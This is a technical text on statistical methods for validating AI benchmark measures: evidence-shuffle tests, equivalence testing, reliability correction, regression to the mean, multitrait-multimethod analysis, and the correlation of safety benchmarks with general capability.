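A metadata classifier can only find the clues that researchers thought to include. Even if it finds none, the candidate may still ignore the evidence. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, therefore combines a metadata check with a test that swaps the evidence. The Metadata Prior Dominance Score is

$$\text{MPDS} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{meta}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}}},$$

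where $\text{Acc}_{\text{full}}$ is a system's accuracy with all the information and $\text{Acc}_{\text{meta}}$ is the accuracy of a simple rule that predicts the most common label for each kind of metadata. The other statistic is

$$\Delta\text{Evi} = \text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{shuf}},$$

where $\text{Acc}_{\text{shuf}}$ is the system's accuracy after researchers shuffle the evidence between items but leave the questions and labels in place. If $\Delta\text{Evi}$ is near 0, the system does just as well with the wrong evidence.

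Shao built an artificial version of the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA in which the MPDS was 0.643, meaning that metadata alone gave 64.3% of the full accuracy. $\Delta\text{Evi}$ was 0, so the evidence contributed nothing, and the remaining accuracy must have come from clues that the metadata rule missed. A researcher who looked only at the MPDS might have attributed that remainder to the evidence.

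Even the 64.3% mostly reflects how common one label was. If $c$ is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label, the chance-corrected version is

$$\text{MPDS}_+ = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{meta}} - c}{\text{Acc}_{\text{full}} - c},$$

and its value here was only 0.03. A chance-corrected metadata check would have found almost no leakage in a test that didn't depend on the evidence at all. Shao constructed this example on purpose and found no natural benchmark with the same pattern, so it isn't clear how often this happens in practice.

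A $\Delta\text{Evi}$ near 0 can also mean the system is too weak to use the evidence. The SNLI benchmark asks whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. When Shao shuffled the first sentences, $\Delta\text{Evi}$ was −0.010 for a simple word-based classifier but between 0.26 and 0.37 for four neural language models. One of those models reached 59.75% accuracy from the second sentence alone, so a benchmark can contain strong clues and still depend on the evidence. In a version of HotpotQA rebuilt from real data, $\Delta\text{Evi}$ stayed near 0 even with stronger models, but 578 of the 600 test items had the same label, so the evidence could add little.

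Researchers can swap the logs of the two agents in a matched pair while leaving the code names, job descriptions and file order unchanged. If the original recovery scores were 0 and 0.75, they should swap too. If each score stays with its code name, the scorer is using metadata.

Swapping logs between agents on the same job is a better test than using logs from random jobs, because a scorer could detect that a random log doesn't fit. This may have happened with FEVER, a benchmark for testing whether models can judge if evidence supports a claim. $\Delta\text{Evi}$ was above 0.6 for all four neural models, but after the evidence was shuffled, one model abstained on at least 1,980 of the 2,000 claims. It may have needed only to detect that the evidence was about another subject. Swapping logs within a job still leaves some clues, such as a log's length.

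### When length is part of the construct

Some of these clues may be part of what the score is supposed to measure. An agent that repairs more errors will usually have a longer log, so removing every effect of length could remove real differences in recovery. The same problem arises with MT-Bench, whose labels come from human votes. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether surface features predict those votes because the benchmark is flawed or because people's preferences depend partly on length.

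Whether a feature belongs in a measure depends on how researchers define the construct. Chen and colleagues point out that making a sentence more formal should affect a judgement of its tone, but not a judgement of whether it overstates the evidence. Similarly, length belongs in the definition of concision but not of recovery, since writing long comments doesn't repair anything. Researchers should settle the definition, like the intended use, before the test.

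If a feature does belong to the construct, it should be one of the comparators. A concision score that ranks answers exactly as a word count does may be valid, but the word count already provides that ranking.

If the feature is only a by-product, researchers need some pairs in which it points to the wrong system. For the recovery score, they could pair an agent that repairs most of its errors quickly with one that keeps trying the same failed fix. A score that only tracks log length would get this pair wrong. If the better agent has the longer log in half of the pairs and the shorter log in the other half, length no longer helps identify the better agent overall. Balancing the pairs this way is better than accepting only pairs with equally long logs, which would exclude many agents whose repairs take extra steps.

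## Measurement noise, false matches and false differences

Chance can make two different systems look equal, or two equal systems look different, even if the pair contains no clues to the answer. This happens because every score comes from a limited number of tasks, and a different set would give a slightly different score.

### Why "no significant difference" is not a match

Two systems can differ even when an ordinary significance test finds no significant difference between their scores, though researchers often treat such systems as equal. The test only measures how surprising the data would be if the true difference were zero, and a small amount of data is rarely surprising. For the two agents that each completed 40 of 50 jobs, the observed difference is zero, so no test could find it significant, but the 90% confidence interval for the true difference runs from about −13 to +13 percentage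 points.

Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all based that conclusion on a non-significant result. In AI, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to the original, and none stated an equivalence margin in advance.

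To show a match, researchers have to reject the possibility that the difference is large. The usual method is the *two one-sided tests* procedure, or TOST. Let $m$ be the equivalence margin, $d$ the observed difference on the comparator and $SE$ its standard error. One test tries to reject a true difference of $-m$ or lower, and the other a true difference of $m$ or higher. At the 5% level, both succeed if

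$$\frac{d+m}{SE} \ge 1.645 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{d-m}{SE} \le -1.645.$$

This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval to lie entirely between $-m$ and $m$. The two agents with 50 jobs each would pass only if the margin were wider than 13 points.

Two scores can be equivalent even when the difference between them is statistically significant. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on Korean and English versions of the same puzzles, using an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four models had significantly different scores in the two languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 points. With little data, researchers can establish neither a difference nor equivalence.

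The right margin depends on what the match is for. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 points to test whether eight models with similar results were equivalent, because the gap between them and another group of models was 30 to 48 points. For a matched pair, the margin should be too small to explain the pair's difference on the candidate measure. When every agent errs on 40% of jobs, recovery rises 2.5 times as fast as task success, so an undetected 2-point difference in success could change the recovery score by 0.05. A pair matched within 2 points is therefore convincing only if the recovery scores differ by much more than that.

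### How many items a match takes

Suppose two systems both have a true accuracy of 70%, and researchers want an 80% chance of showing that they are equal within 2 points. The test can fail because the observed difference is too high or because it is too low, so each of these may happen at most 10% of the time. This requires $m$ to be at least $1.645 + 1.282 = 2.927$ standard errors. If each system answers its own $n$ items, the variance of the difference is $2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 / n$, which gives

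$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 \times 2.927^2}{0.02^2} \approx 9{,}000 \text{ items per system.}$$

Both systems usually answer the same items, which helps because items that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. If their results on individual items correlate at $\rho$, the variance of the difference between their scores is multiplied by $1-\rho$. With a correlation of 0.5, about 4,500 shared items are enough.

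The cost rises quickly if the margin is narrower or the systems aren't exactly equal.

| Margin | True difference | Separate items, per system | Shared items, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0 | 9,000 | 4,500 |
| 2 points | 1 point | 26,000 | 13,000 |
| 1 point | 0 | 36,000 | 18,000 |

Near-copies need fewer items because they disagree less often. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* lists how many items are needed to compare a compressed model with its original on various benchmarks. But its formula allows a 20% chance of failure on each side, while Lakens's allows 10%, so its counts give about 60% power instead of the stated 80%. Multiplying them by 1.39 corrects this. For example, two compressed versions of one model were 0.58 points apart on 1,000 word problems but disagreed on 17.7% of them. The paper's formula requires 2,730 items for a 2-point margin, and the corrected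 figure is about 3,780.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) examined how well two public leaderboards can separate models that answered the same questions. A gap between two models' scores is *unresolved* if the benchmark has too few questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. Of 40 comparisons between models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 11 were unresolved. So were 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent models in the top ten on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions.

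Kotawala notes that an unresolved gap does not mean that two models are equal. Some pairs on such a list may well be matches, but each needs its own equivalence test before it is used as one. On a benchmark with 10,042 questions, Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B were 0.46 points apart. The gap was significant by one version of the test (p = 0.049) and not by another (p = 0.054). This disagreement hardly matters for matching, because the p-values imply a 90% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.8 points, which makes the models equivalent within ±2 points.

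These calculations assume that the questions are independent. If one model is better at law and the other at physics, the gap between them depends on how many questions the benchmark has on each subject. A thousand law questions also provide less information than a thousand unrelated ones. The models ranked sixth and seventh on MMLU-Pro were 0.08 points apart. Kotawala's figures imply a 90% interval of about ±0.7 points around that gap if the questions are independent, but about ±2.5 points after allowing for their grouping into 14 subjects. With the wider interval, we can no longer conclude that the two models match to within 2 points.

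Adding questions also doesn't remove noise from other sources, such as the prompt and the scoring rule. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) found that Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points on a set of science questions when the prompt contained no solved examples, but Qwen led by 16.6 points when it contained two. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, a different rule for extracting the final answer raised one model's accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs. Researchers should therefore repeat the equivalence test under each commonly used prompt and scoring rule.

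### Regression to the mean

Choosing models because their scores match can also produce a false match. Suppose one family of models averages 60 on the comparator and another averages 80, and researchers pick one model from each that scored 70. The model from the weaker family was probably a little lucky to score that far above its family's average, and the model from the stronger family was probably a little unlucky. On a new test, both scores will tend to move back towards their family averages, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

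The size of the movement depends on *reliability*, the share of a score's variance that is not measurement noise. If the observed score is $X$, the family mean $\mu$ and the reliability within the family $\alpha$, the expected true score is

$$E(T \mid X) = \alpha X + (1-\alpha)\mu.$$

With a reliability of 0.8, the model from the weaker family has an expected true score of $0.8 \times 70 + 0.2 \times 60 = 68$, and the other has $0.8 \times 70 + 0.2 \times 80 = 72$. Suppose the candidate is redundant and measures the same ability with new questions. The second model will still tend to score 4 points higher on it, and researchers may conclude that the candidate measures something the comparator does not.

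Independent evidence may not reveal the mistake. If the construct rises with general ability, the independent check will also tend to rate the second model higher, so the redundant candidate will seem to have ranked the pair correctly. If scores within each family have a standard deviation of 10 points and the candidate is as noisy as the comparator, the candidate would rate the second model higher in about 68% of such pairs, compared with 50% for a random score.

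The effect can be large in real data. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* looked at 34 people with low physical health scores who were in the control group of a health-coaching study. Their average score rose from 36.65 to 44.93 on the second test, although they had received no coaching. The whole sample averaged 53.12 on the first test.

Leaderboards add a similar bias. According to *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), models near the top tend to have inflated scores even among models that are equally good on average, and private benchmarks have the same problem because the bias comes from sampling noise. Matching the best of twenty versions of a weak model with an ordinary version of a strong one will therefore tend to create a false match.

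A strict equivalence test removes most of this bias. If the comparator is precise enough to show that two models score within 2 points of each other, its noise is small compared with a 10-point spread within a family, and the expected shift is a few hundredths of a point. When researchers can't run enough items for that precision, they can match models on expected true scores instead of observed ones, or choose both models from the same family.

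They can also run the comparator again on new items and treat the second score as if it came from the candidate. *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact* describes this check for experiments with students, in which researchers give two tests before the treatment and check that their analysis finds no "effect" on the second. If the comparator's second run separates the matched systems in a consistent direction, the match was false, and the candidate separating them too is not evidence that it adds anything.

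### Correcting a correlation for noise

Noise also makes correlations smaller. Two measures of exactly the same ability will correlate well below 1 if both are noisy, so a redundant candidate can look distinct. The standard correction, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, divides the observed correlation by the square root of the two reliabilities:

$$r_{\text{true}} = \frac{r_{\text{obs}}}{\sqrt{\alpha_f\,\alpha_g}}.$$

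Suppose the candidate and the comparator correlate at 0.72 and have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. The corrected correlation is $0.72/\sqrt{0.56} \approx 0.96$. The observed scores share about 52% of their variance, but the underlying abilities share about 93%. The candidate is probably close to a duplicate of the comparator, although the observed correlation made it look moderately new.

To estimate reliability, researchers can split the items in half at random, score every system on both halves and correlate the two sets of scores. This gives the reliability of a test half as long. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it for a test $K$ times as long:

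$$\alpha_K = \frac{K\alpha_1}{1+(K-1)\alpha_1}.$$

With $K=2$, a correlation of 0.67 between halves gives a reliability of 0.80 for the whole test. Reliability also depends on how much the systems differ. A test with a noise standard deviation of 2 points has a reliability of about 0.96 if the systems' true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 0.50 if the true scores also have a standard deviation of 2. A reliability estimate from a wide range of models therefore shouldn't be used to correct a correlation among a few leading ones.

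The correction can also support a claim that two things differ. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) studied which questions language models answer differently when the prompt includes irrelevant text. The affected questions were almost uncorrelated between models. Noise alone couldn't explain this on MMLU-Pro, because the measurements were reliable enough that a true correlation of 0.30 would still have appeared as at least 0.22.

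But the correction fails when reliability is low. Li and Ni applied it to the correlation between two measures of how hard images are for a classifier to learn, separately for each of 100 image classes. In 70 classes, the corrected correlation was above 1 in magnitude, which is impossible for a real correlation, and the largest was about 24,000. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero, which made the formula's denominator tiny. The correction also assumes that errors in the two measures are independent, but in the same data, errors from the same training run correlated at 0.28, which would inflate the observed correlation.

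Li and Ni recommend correcting a correlation only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals. This avoids impossible values and makes the corrected correlation smaller. A smaller correlation makes a candidate measure look more distinct, so this approach is cautious for showing that two measures are related, but not for showing that a candidate is new.

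A researcher who claims that a measure is new should therefore check whether a corrected correlation of 1 is still plausible. In the example above, the corrected correlation falls to 0.90 if both reliabilities are 0.05 higher and rises to 1.03 if they are 0.05 lower. Sampling error matters more. With 40 independent systems, the 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.72 runs from about 0.53 to 0.84. After correction, it runs from 0.70 to above 1, so 40 systems would be too few to distinguish a duplicate from a measure that shares only half its true variance with the comparator.

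### How a noisy comparator creates added value

The same problem affects regression, the usual method for testing whether a candidate improves a prediction after "controlling for" the comparator. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrated it with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and the relationship disappears after controlling for the recorded temperature. They then replaced the recorded temperature with people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40. Ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of simulations of 120 days, because sales carried information about the temperature that the ratings missed.

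A redundant candidate can add to a noisy comparator in the same way. Suppose both measure one ability with reliability $\alpha$, and the ability correlates with some outcome at $\rho$. If all the variables are standardized, the regression gives each measure a coefficient of

$$\frac{\rho\sqrt{\alpha}}{1+\alpha}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and a reliability of $\alpha = 0.8$, each coefficient is about 0.25. Both measures help because the average of two noisy readings is more accurate than either one. With these values and a sample of 300, Westfall and Yarkoni calculated that both measures would be statistically significant more than 65% of the time. Researchers who take this as evidence of two constructs would usually be wrong, even though a reliability of 0.8 meets the usual standard in psychology.

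Larger samples make the error more likely. The coefficient of 0.25 doesn't shrink as the sample grows, but its standard error does, so eventually both measures are almost certain to be significant. For AI, this is most serious when each job or conversation counts as a separate case, because a study of agents can easily have thousands of cases and a score from a single job is usually unreliable. Samples are much smaller when each case is a whole system. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations for a sample of 30, the false-positive rate was 12% with a reliability of 0.4 and 7% with a reliability of 0.8, against the intended 5%.

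Westfall and Yarkoni's remedy is to include the noise in the statistical model. A *structural equation model* uses several indicators of each construct, such as scores on separate sets of questions, to estimate what the indicators have in common, and then predicts the outcome from those estimates. With only one score per construct, researchers can assume a range of reliabilities and report how high they must be for the candidate measure to still add something. They did this for two questionnaires that both measure agreeableness. Each seemed to improve on the other's prediction of drug use only if the reliabilities were at least 0.92. The reliabilities estimated from the data were 0.73 and 0.79, so the results no longer supported two separate constructs.

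Accounting for measurement error in the comparator requires more data. In a simulation where the candidate overlapped strongly with the comparator and had a true partial correlation of 0.2 with the outcome, an 80% chance of detecting the candidate's contribution required about 200 cases with a perfectly reliable comparator. It required about 400 cases when the comparator's reliability was 0.8, and 2,300 when it was 0.4. There aren't 2,300 unrelated AI systems to study. Adding items to the comparator is usually much easier than finding more systems. By the Spearman–Brown formula, four times as many items would raise a reliability of 0.4 to 0.73 and a reliability of 0.8 to 0.94.

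### How much a count of correct pairs proves

Once the pairs are sound, researchers can count how often the candidate ranks the right system higher. The *sign test* gives the probability that random scores would do at least as well. If there are $n$ independent pairs and the candidate gets $k$ right,

$$p = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n.$$

Nine correct out of 12 gives $p = 299/4096 \approx 0.073$, which misses the usual 5% threshold, while 10 out of 12 gives 0.019, which meets it. Researchers should decide in advance how to count ties, since dropping a few can change the result.

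Twelve pairs are also too few to detect many good measures. A candidate that ranks 80% of pairs correctly in the long run would get at least 10 of 12 right only about 56% of the time. With 20 pairs, it would need at least 15 right and would succeed about 80% of the time.

A significant result shows only that the candidate does better than random scores. In the earlier example of regression to the mean, a redundant candidate ranked 68% of falsely matched pairs correctly, so it would get at least nine of 12 such pairs right about 43% of the time. Researchers therefore also need to score the comparator on the same pairs.

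The sign test assumes independent pairs, but AI systems are often related. *PhyloLM* (2024) points out that developers build most new language models from existing ones, and it could reconstruct known family relationships from the models' outputs alone. Suppose the 12 pairs form four groups of three, with each group comparing versions of the same two models. If the versions always give the same result, nine correct pairs amount to three correct groups out of four. Random scores would get at least three groups right 5 times in 16, so the p-value is 0.31 instead of 0.073.

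Models from different developers can also make similar mistakes. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), the results of 17 models that answer questions about images correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 across families. By one measure, the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges from seven families were worth about two independent votes. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models' errors on estimation questions were strongly correlated, but models from the same family weren't detectably more alike than others. Models chosen from different developers may therefore not be independent.

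These studies measured whether models fail on the same questions. Such shared mistakes help with matching, because they make the difference between two models' scores more precise. The sign test has a problem only if the candidate measure's errors in ranking one pair of models tend to recur in other pairs, for example because it overrates every model with a certain style of fine-tuning. Correlations between answers can't show how common this is.

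The safest approach is to use each system in only one pair and each combination of families only once. If that leaves too few pairs, researchers can keep related ones but treat each group as a single case, or use a statistical model that includes family. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) used such a model in a study of multilingual benchmarks, and warns that ignoring these groups makes confidence intervals too narrow. Researchers should also repeat the analysis leaving out one family at a time, to see whether a single family produced the result.

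### Pairs found by searching

If the candidate measured nothing and researchers tested all 780 pairs among forty systems for a difference at the 5% level, about 39 pairs would show a significant difference by chance. Reporting only the best five could make a worthless measure look very good. The false results also cluster, because each system appears in 39 pairs and one score that is unusually high by chance can produce many of them.

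One solution is to require stronger evidence for each pair. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00006 for 780 pairs. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given difference, researchers would then need about three times as many items. When Kotawala applied this correction to the 40 leaderboard comparisons, the number left unresolved rose from 11 to 14.

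A simpler remedy is to choose promising pairs using half of the items and test them on the other half. Researchers write down the chosen pairs and which system they expect to score higher in each, then run both the equivalence test and the candidate measure on the second half. If all 39 false differences were retested, only about one would again be significant in the same direction. The split also exposes false matches, because systems that scored the same through luck will tend to score differently on the second half.

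The testing half must be large enough for the equivalence test by itself, so a test that needs 4,500 shared items requires a benchmark of 9,000. Related items, such as several questions about one passage, should stay in the same half, or the noise they share will appear in both halves.

Splitting the items doesn't protect against differences that are stable but meaningless. The permanent random number from earlier would separate the same models in both halves, and only independent evidence about the construct would show that it is meaningless. The split also doesn't show that a result holds for other systems. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) selected questionnaire items using half of each model's runs and checked them on the other half. Reliability hardly changed, but both halves came from the same 25 models, and the paper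 notes that this doesn't show how the items would perform on a new sample of models. Researchers who want to generalize should also set aside some model families until they have fixed the candidate's formula and the rules for choosing pairs.

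## What scores across many systems show

One matched pair can show that the recovery score isn't redundant, but not how often it separates agents that score the same on older measures. Correlations across many systems help estimate that. If a candidate measure and a comparator are linearly related with correlation $r$, the candidate's standard deviation among systems with the same comparator score is $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times its standard deviation among all systems. If the scores also follow a bivariate normal distribution, the chance that the two measures rank two random systems in opposite orders is $\arccos(r)/\pi$.

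| Correlation | Typical candidate gap between matched systems, compared with random ones | Pairs ranked in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 87% | 33% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 44% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 31% | 10% |
| 0.99 | 14% | 5% |

Even at a correlation of 0.90, two matched systems typically differ on the candidate by almost half as much as two random ones. Some of that difference is noise, so researchers should correct the correlation for reliability before they use the table.

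### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Campbell and Fiske's multitrait-multimethod matrix helps to separate the effect of what two scores measure from the effect of how they measure it. To build one for coding agents, researchers could measure recovery and planning, each once with software tests and once with a language-model judge, and correlate all four scores across the same agents. Here are some invented results:

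| | Recovery, tests | Planning, tests | Recovery, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, tests | 0.40 | | |
| Recovery, judge | 0.55 | 0.35 | |
| Planning, judge | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The two recovery scores correlate at 0.55 and the two planning scores at 0.50. These correlations should be well above zero, because each is between two measures of the same construct. They are also higher, as they should be, than the correlations of 0.30 and 0.35 between scores that differ in both construct and method.

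The hardest requirement is that correlations between different methods of measuring the same construct exceed those between different constructs measured by the same method. Recovery and planning correlate at 0.40 when software tests measure both, which is low enough to meet the requirement, but at 0.75 when the judge rates both, which is too high. The judge's ratings probably reflect one overall impression of each agent, as the schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates in 1934 seem to have done.

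### Fifty-three models on forty-eight benchmarks

Real benchmarks rarely form such a grid, because different people designed them for different purposes. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai and colleagues adapted the method to existing benchmarks. They ran 53 models from 31 families on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. Each benchmark got one of 11 concept labels, such as reasoning or bias, based on its creators' account of what it measured or on an earlier survey.

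They then excluded eight benchmarks. On four, the best model barely beat the median one. On the other four, the rankings disagreed with those of HELM, an earlier large evaluation, probably because of how the models formatted their answers. For each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks, the researchers correlated the two rankings of the models, then compared the correlations for pairs that shared a label with those for pairs that didn't.

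Scores on capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly consistently, but scores on safety benchmarks often didn't. Many correlations between benchmarks that shared the label refusal, safety detection or bias were near zero or negative. This looks like jingle, where different things share a name, although Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the benchmarks are badly made. Bias may have several dimensions. For example, a model could be fair to women in loan decisions but not in the stories it writes.

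The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. Reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with one another, so the two labels hardly distinguished the benchmarks. Summarization was the only capability concept that was distinct from the others.

The researchers checked this with answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the right-or-wrong results and predicted them in two ways. One statistical model gave each AI system a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. The gain from separate abilities is

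$$\Delta\text{AUC} = \text{AUC}_{\text{separate}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{shared}}.$$

A value near 0 means that one ability predicts the answers as well as two.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Same capability label | 0.012 |
| Same safety label | 0.032 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
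| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

The gain from pairing a reasoning benchmark with a knowledge benchmark lies between the gains from pairing two benchmarks of the same kind, so the different names make no visible difference. The confidence intervals are narrow (0.010 to 0.011 for this comparison), but they come from resampling questions, so they don't measure how much the results would change with a different set of models.

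### Refusal and over-refusal

The clearest separation was between refusal and over-refusal benchmarks. A refusal benchmark tests whether a model declines harmful requests, so a model can do well by declining everything. Over-refusal benchmarks therefore test whether a model also declines harmless requests.

Refusal and over-refusal results had a strong inverse correlation, so models that did better on one tended to do worse on the other. That makes the separation harder to interpret, because a perfectly inverse score would be redundant, as error rate is once accuracy is known. The shared-ability model can't represent an inverse relationship, because in it more ability improves results on both benchmarks. The researchers avoided this problem when comparing privacy and unsafe-behaviour benchmarks with capability benchmarks by reversing the scoring of the first two. If they didn't also reverse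 over-refusal, part of the 0.062 reflects the inverse relationship, which needn't mean that the benchmarks measure separate abilities.

Comparing models that decline harmful requests at the same rate would be more informative here. If two models both decline 90% of harmful requests, but one declines 5% of harmless requests and the other 40%, measuring over-refusal clearly adds information. A strong inverse correlation suggests that such pairs are less common than the large gain implies.

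### The effect of the scoring format

Desai and colleagues also found the method effects that Campbell and Fiske warned about. A gender-bias score from one benchmark correlated more strongly with a racial-bias score from the same benchmark than with gender-bias scores from other benchmarks. In a matrix of bias measures, the correlations would therefore depend more on the design of the benchmark than on the group it covers.

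The researchers used a regression to predict how strongly two benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension or refusal correlate, based on whether they share a concept and whether they share a scoring format. With three formats (multiple choice, free answers checked for an exact match, and free answers graded by a language model), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for concept. With only two formats, model-graded and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058.

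SGBench-mcq, the multiple-choice version of a refusal benchmark, shows the effect of format well because it grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks and not with the refusal benchmarks that a language model graded. The regression is less conclusive because the benchmarks weren't designed to pair each concept with each grading method. If most model-graded benchmarks in the set concern refusal, the analysis can't fully separate the effect of grading from the effect of the concept. Scoring the same answers in two formats would separate them for any one benchmark.

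A low correlation between the recovery score and an existing benchmark may show only that one uses a judge and the other uses software tests. Researchers should therefore include at least one comparator with the same format as the candidate.

### BBQ and the bias label

BBQ is a popular benchmark for social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may choose John because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly.

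To test whether BBQ's accuracy score belongs with the bias benchmarks, Desai and colleagues calculated

$$\text{relabelling statistic} = \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{reasoning}} - \overline{|\rho|}_{\text{bias}},$$

where each term is the average size of BBQ-accuracy's rank correlations with benchmarks of that label, ignoring the sign. The result was 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23), so BBQ-accuracy was closer to reasoning than to bias. This matters in practice because it is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial model.

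A similar test placed DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, closer to knowledge, with a statistic of 0.14. This result is less reliable than the one for BBQ. The researchers suspected BBQ because of an earlier study, but they chose to test DecodingTrust-Fair after seeing its correlations in the same data, so its p-value of 0.002 is probably too small.

The same statistic supported OR-Bench's label as an over-refusal benchmark. It was between −0.62 and −0.52 for reasoning, knowledge and comprehension, so OR-Bench was much closer to other over-refusal benchmarks than to benchmarks of those three abilities.

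The models included 27 released before October 2024 and 26 released later, and the main findings held in both groups. The findings may not hold for agents, because the study included only tasks that a model completes in a single turn. The data are public, so someone with a new single-turn benchmark can run it on some of the same models and repeat these comparisons at fairly low cost.

### The general capability factor

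BBQ-accuracy could also look like a reasoning benchmark because both depend on the general capability factor, the statistical dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in models' benchmark scores.

The simplest way to estimate it is with *principal component analysis*. Researchers first rescale every benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then look for the weighted sum of benchmarks that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum, the first principal component, gives each model one capability score. If $k$ benchmarks all correlate with one another at $\bar r$, its share of the total variance is

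$$\frac{1+(k-1)\bar r}{k}.$$

In Zhu's data, twelve benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.79. The formula gives 81%, and the actual share was 79.4%. A large general factor therefore mostly means that the benchmarks correlate strongly. It doesn't show that models have one underlying ability, because scores would also rise together if newer models improved at many separate things.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues used this method to test whether safety benchmarks measured anything besides capability. They built a capability score from twelve benchmarks and correlated it with safety scores, which they rescaled so that higher meant safer. The main results covered 26 chat models, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral.

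| Benchmark | Intended property | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Fit with human preferences | 0.79 |
| BBQ, answer given in the text | Bias | 0.77 |
| BBQ, answer not given | Bias | −0.37 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

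About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely, so a developer could present a gain in capability as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues called this *safetywashing*. They considered WMDP safe from it because more capable models score worse on that benchmark. But a measure can be redundant whether its correlation with capability is positive or negative, and WMDP's correlation of −0.88 makes its score fairly easy to predict from capability.

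Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 0.40 as low. With 26 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from almost 0 to 0.68, so two measures with a "low" correlation could easily overlap substantially. They also point out that a low correlation isn't evidence of a benchmark's quality.

Their most useful example concerns calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If $c$ is the confidence and $p_c$ the share of answers that are correct at that confidence, a common measure called the Brier score splits into two parts:

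$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\left[(p_c-c)^2\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[p_c(1-p_c)\right].$$

The Brier score, where lower is better, can be split into two parts. The first measures calibration, and the second falls as accuracy approaches 100%. If one model is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24. Across chat models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.955, while the square root of the calibration part alone correlated at only 0.201. The Brier score is a poor way to compare calibration between models because it largely repeats accuracy, and the calibration part adds more when reported separately.

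Desai and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons between concepts don't account for the general factor. They suggest removing each benchmark's relationship with the first principal component and then correlating what remains. Without that step, almost any benchmark that depends on general capability will look closer to reasoning than to bias, because reasoning benchmarks correlate with one another and bias benchmarks often don't. The BBQ result is good evidence that BBQ-accuracy doesn't measure what other bias benchmarks measure, but weaker evidence that it measures reasoning in particular.

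### Adjusting for model size and release date

Benchmarks may correlate partly because large models do better than small ones on nearly everything. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns tested this on 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult language and logic problems. For each task, he fitted an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its number of parameters $n$:

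$$\text{score} = c + \frac{1-c}{1+\exp\left[-\alpha(\log n-\beta)\right]}.$$

Here $c$ is the score from guessing, $\beta$ reflects the task's difficulty, and $\alpha$ reflects how steeply scores rise with size. Kearns then subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones and correlated what was left. The average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explained some of the overlap but not most of it. Parameter count is an incomplete measure of scale, because it ignores how much data a model was trained on.

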